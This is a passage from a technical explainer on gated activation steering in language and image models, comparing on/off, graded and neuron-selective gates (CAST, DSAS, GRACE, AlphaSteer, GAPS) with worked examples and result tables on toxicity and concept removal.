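The condition in effect requires that the gate add no missed targets, the error that critics of gating worry about. Setting the threshold from ordinary text controls the false positive rate but does not ensure that the condition holds. The biology result suggests that it may not have held exactly. If clamping reduced accuracy to the 25% expected from guessing on flagged questions and left it at 100% on the others, a score of 29.64% would imply that the gate missed about 6% of the questions. Incomplete removal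 on flagged questions could also explain the score.

The theorem is about the number of altered inputs rather than wrong answers, so it does not cover the harm done to each flagged input. The gate could do more harm to each one than static clamping, because it clamps every selected feature on every token of a flagged passage, while static clamping changes only features that are already active.

### When a partial correction helps

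A graded gate applies a strength s between 0 and 1 instead of choosing between the two. Whether this helps depends on how harm grows with strength. Let q again be the probability that an input contains the artifact, and B and D the gain and loss from full suppression. If gain and loss are both proportional to s, the expected change is

s × (q × B − (1 − q) × D)

This is largest at s = 1 when the bracket is positive and at s = 0 when it is negative, so no gate, including a graded one, can do better than an on/off gate with the right threshold.

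The result changes if small corrections do little harm, for instance because most clean images lie far enough from the decision boundary to survive a small displacement. If the loss grows with the square of s, the best strength is

s = q × B / (2 × (1 − q) × D), up to a maximum of 1

In the skin example, B is 37 points and D is 16, so the break-even probability is 30.2%. An on/off gate would therefore leave alone an image with a 20% probability of containing a reflection. If the loss grows with the square of the suppression strength, the best strength for that image is 0.29, and the expected gain is 1.1 points. Above a probability of 46%, full strength is best, so the graded gate helps only with images below that probability.

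A graded gate cannot help when clean and artifact images have the same activations, like the two moles at (5, 5) in the two-neuron example, because it must suppress both equally.

### Graded gates in practice

Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS), first released in December 2025, is a graded gate that works with many steering methods. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replace the activations t of each token with a mixture:

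(1 − g) × t + g × T(t)

T(t) is the result of full steering, and g is a small classifier's estimate of the probability that the token belongs to the unwanted kind of text. If full steering would add 10 to a neuron's activation, gated steering adds 9 for a token with g = 0.9 and 0.5 for a token with g = 0.05. Each steered layer has its own classifier, trained on the average activations of 32 toxic and 32 ordinary sentences.

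The tests measured how often three models continued a provocative prompt with toxic text. Each method was set to the strength that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity on Wikipedia text by more than 5% or lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3%. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. CAA, ITI and LinEAS are steering methods. The figures are percentages of toxic continuations.

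| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| CAA, no gate | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| CAA, graded gate | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| ITI, no gate | 16.5 | 7.0 | 18.8 |
| ITI, graded gate | 11.8 | 3.2 | 13.8 |
| LinEAS, no gate | 9.8 | 6.5 | 15.6 |
| LinEAS, graded gate | 4.0 | 2.3 | 12.8 |
| CAST, on/off gate | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |

The graded gate reduced toxicity in all nine comparisons with ungated steering. The comparison with the on/off gate, CAST, is less clear. CAST did better than graded ITI on both Qwen models, but on Gemma it did worse than every ungated method. It left Gemma's perplexity and MMLU accuracy almost unchanged, so its gate probably triggered rarely on ordinary text and also missed much of the toxic text. The two gates use different detectors, so the table does not show whether the graded form or a better detector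 explains the difference.

If a graded gate's classifier has learned nothing useful, its probabilities stay near 0.5, and every token receives about half the steering. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues regard this as an advantage because the method falls back to ordinary steering. But if the gate is meant to protect ordinary inputs, those inputs lose their protection. The on/off gate in Xun's experiment failed in the opposite way on new data, leaving the targets uncorrected.

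The method also works on a model that generates images. The researchers steered it to blur pictures of six things, including bananas and elephants, and used other pictures as controls. Without a gate, steering blurred pictures with and without the object about equally. With the graded gate, it blurred mainly pictures that showed the object, although the blur typically spread beyond the object.

*GRACE* (Gong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a graded gate to remove concepts from image generators. It estimates a set of directions for the unwanted concept and computes what share of the activations' length lies along them. A steep curve converts this share into a correction strength. With 16 directions in a layer of 1,280 channels, the curve's midpoint is at a share of 0.14. A share of 0.10 gives a strength of 0.16, and a share of 0.20 gives 0.91. Small trained networks make the correction,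 and they also concentrate on these directions. The main results compare the complete method with five others, so they do not show the gate's separate effect.

AlphaSteer, one of the methods in PatchBench, scales steering without a separate gate. It learns a matrix that converts a prompt's activations into a steering vector, constrained so that the vector should vanish for harmless prompts. In the four smaller models, it refused more harmful prompts than CAST and answered more harmless neighbours, but it lowered MMLU accuracy by 2.5 to 10.3 points, compared with 0.1 to 3.4 for CAST. The two methods use different steering vectors, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of scaling. But it does show that a method can protect inputs close to the target better than an on/off gate does, while protecting distant inputs less well.

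### Choosing neurons as well as inputs

Even a perfect gate applies the whole steering vector to every input it flags. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, September 2026) also selects which neurons to change, by adding two per-neuron tests to an existing gate such as CAST or DSAS.

One test, done in advance, selects only neurons whose activations reliably distinguish the unwanted text from other text, as measured by AUROC. With 700 examples of each kind, a neuron's AUROC must be below about 0.39 or above 0.61. The other test runs at every step and checks whether the neuron's current activation is more typical of the unwanted text or of other text, assuming a bell-shaped distribution for each. For example, if a neuron averages 4 in toxic text and 0 elsewhere, with equal spread, the method changes it only when its activation is above 2.

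The two-neuron example shows what such tests could do for artifact suppression. Projection along the poor estimate of the artifact direction, (0.8, −0.6), moves the clean malignant mole from (1, 5) almost to the threshold. It moves the malignant mole with a band-aid from (5, 5) to (3.4, 6.2), which the network labels correctly. The fixed test excludes the second neuron because the band-aid does not affect it. The other test leaves the clean mole's first neuron unchanged because its value is normal, so the clean mole stays at (1, 5).

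The correction is now too weak for the mole with the band-aid, which moves to (3.4, 5) and keeps its wrong label. Doubling the strength moves it to (1.8, 5), which the network labels malignant. The clean mole still doesn't move, so the finer gate helps by allowing a stronger correction.

Fereidouni and colleagues tested this on toxic text and on seven ordinary concepts, such as "baby", "church" and "football". A language model judged whether each continuation in the concept test referred to the concept that steering was meant to remove. The limits on perplexity and MMLU were similar to those in the DSAS study. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations and, for the concepts, how often they still appeared as a percentage of the rate without steering.

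| Gate | Toxic, Gemma 3 4B | Toxic, Qwen 3 1.7B | Concepts, Gemma 3 4B | Concepts, Qwen 3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.52 | 6.42 | 100 | 100 |
| On/off (CAST) | 3.70 | 3.56 | 64.66 | 66.78 |
| On/off, chosen neurons | 2.14 | 2.12 | 49.45 | 61.35 |
| Graded (DSAS) | 3.52 | 4.06 | 67.96 | 66.38 |
| Graded, chosen neurons | 0.48 | 2.32 | 53.05 | 59.24 |

Making the gate graded did not help overall. DSAS did better than CAST in two of the four columns and worse in the other two, so this test does not confirm the advantage over CAST found in some of the DSAS paper's own comparisons. Choosing neurons improved both gates in every column, but about half or more of the references to the unwanted concepts remained, because stronger steering would have exceeded the limits on harm.

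Most of the improvement came from the test that runs at every step, which checks whether neurons are currently expressing the concept. The best version included this test in all eight combinations of gate, model and task. The fixed test, which identifies the neurons that carry the concept, was less dependable on its own and made concept removal in Gemma worse with both gates.

The largest improvement, from 3.52% to 0.48% toxic text, somewhat overstates the difference, because the version with chosen neurons also used more of the allowed loss in performance. Its perplexity was 16.54 and its MMLU score was 0.569, compared with 15.76 and 0.573 for the graded gate alone, and 16.06 and 0.586 without steering.

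The DSAS and GAPS limits also cover only harm to Wikipedia text and exam questions, where CAST's on/off gate had already prevented at least 83% of the loss in PatchBench. A gate that removes references to babies could meet both limits and still disrupt writing about toddlers or pregnancy. The GAPS scores do not measure this kind of harm, which is the closest equivalent of harm to clean photographs of pale skin.

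The test at every step assumes that unwanted and ordinary text are equally common. Fereidouni and colleagues suggest assuming a smaller share of unwanted text where most inputs are harmless. With an on/off gate, the relevant figure is the gate's precision rather than the overall prevalence, because the neuron test matters only after the gate has triggered. In the skin example with 1% prevalence, the gate's precision is 15%, so an activation would have to be about 5.7 times as typical of artifact images as of clean ones before the artifact became the more likely explanation. The published rule changes the neuron as soon as that ratio exceeds 1.
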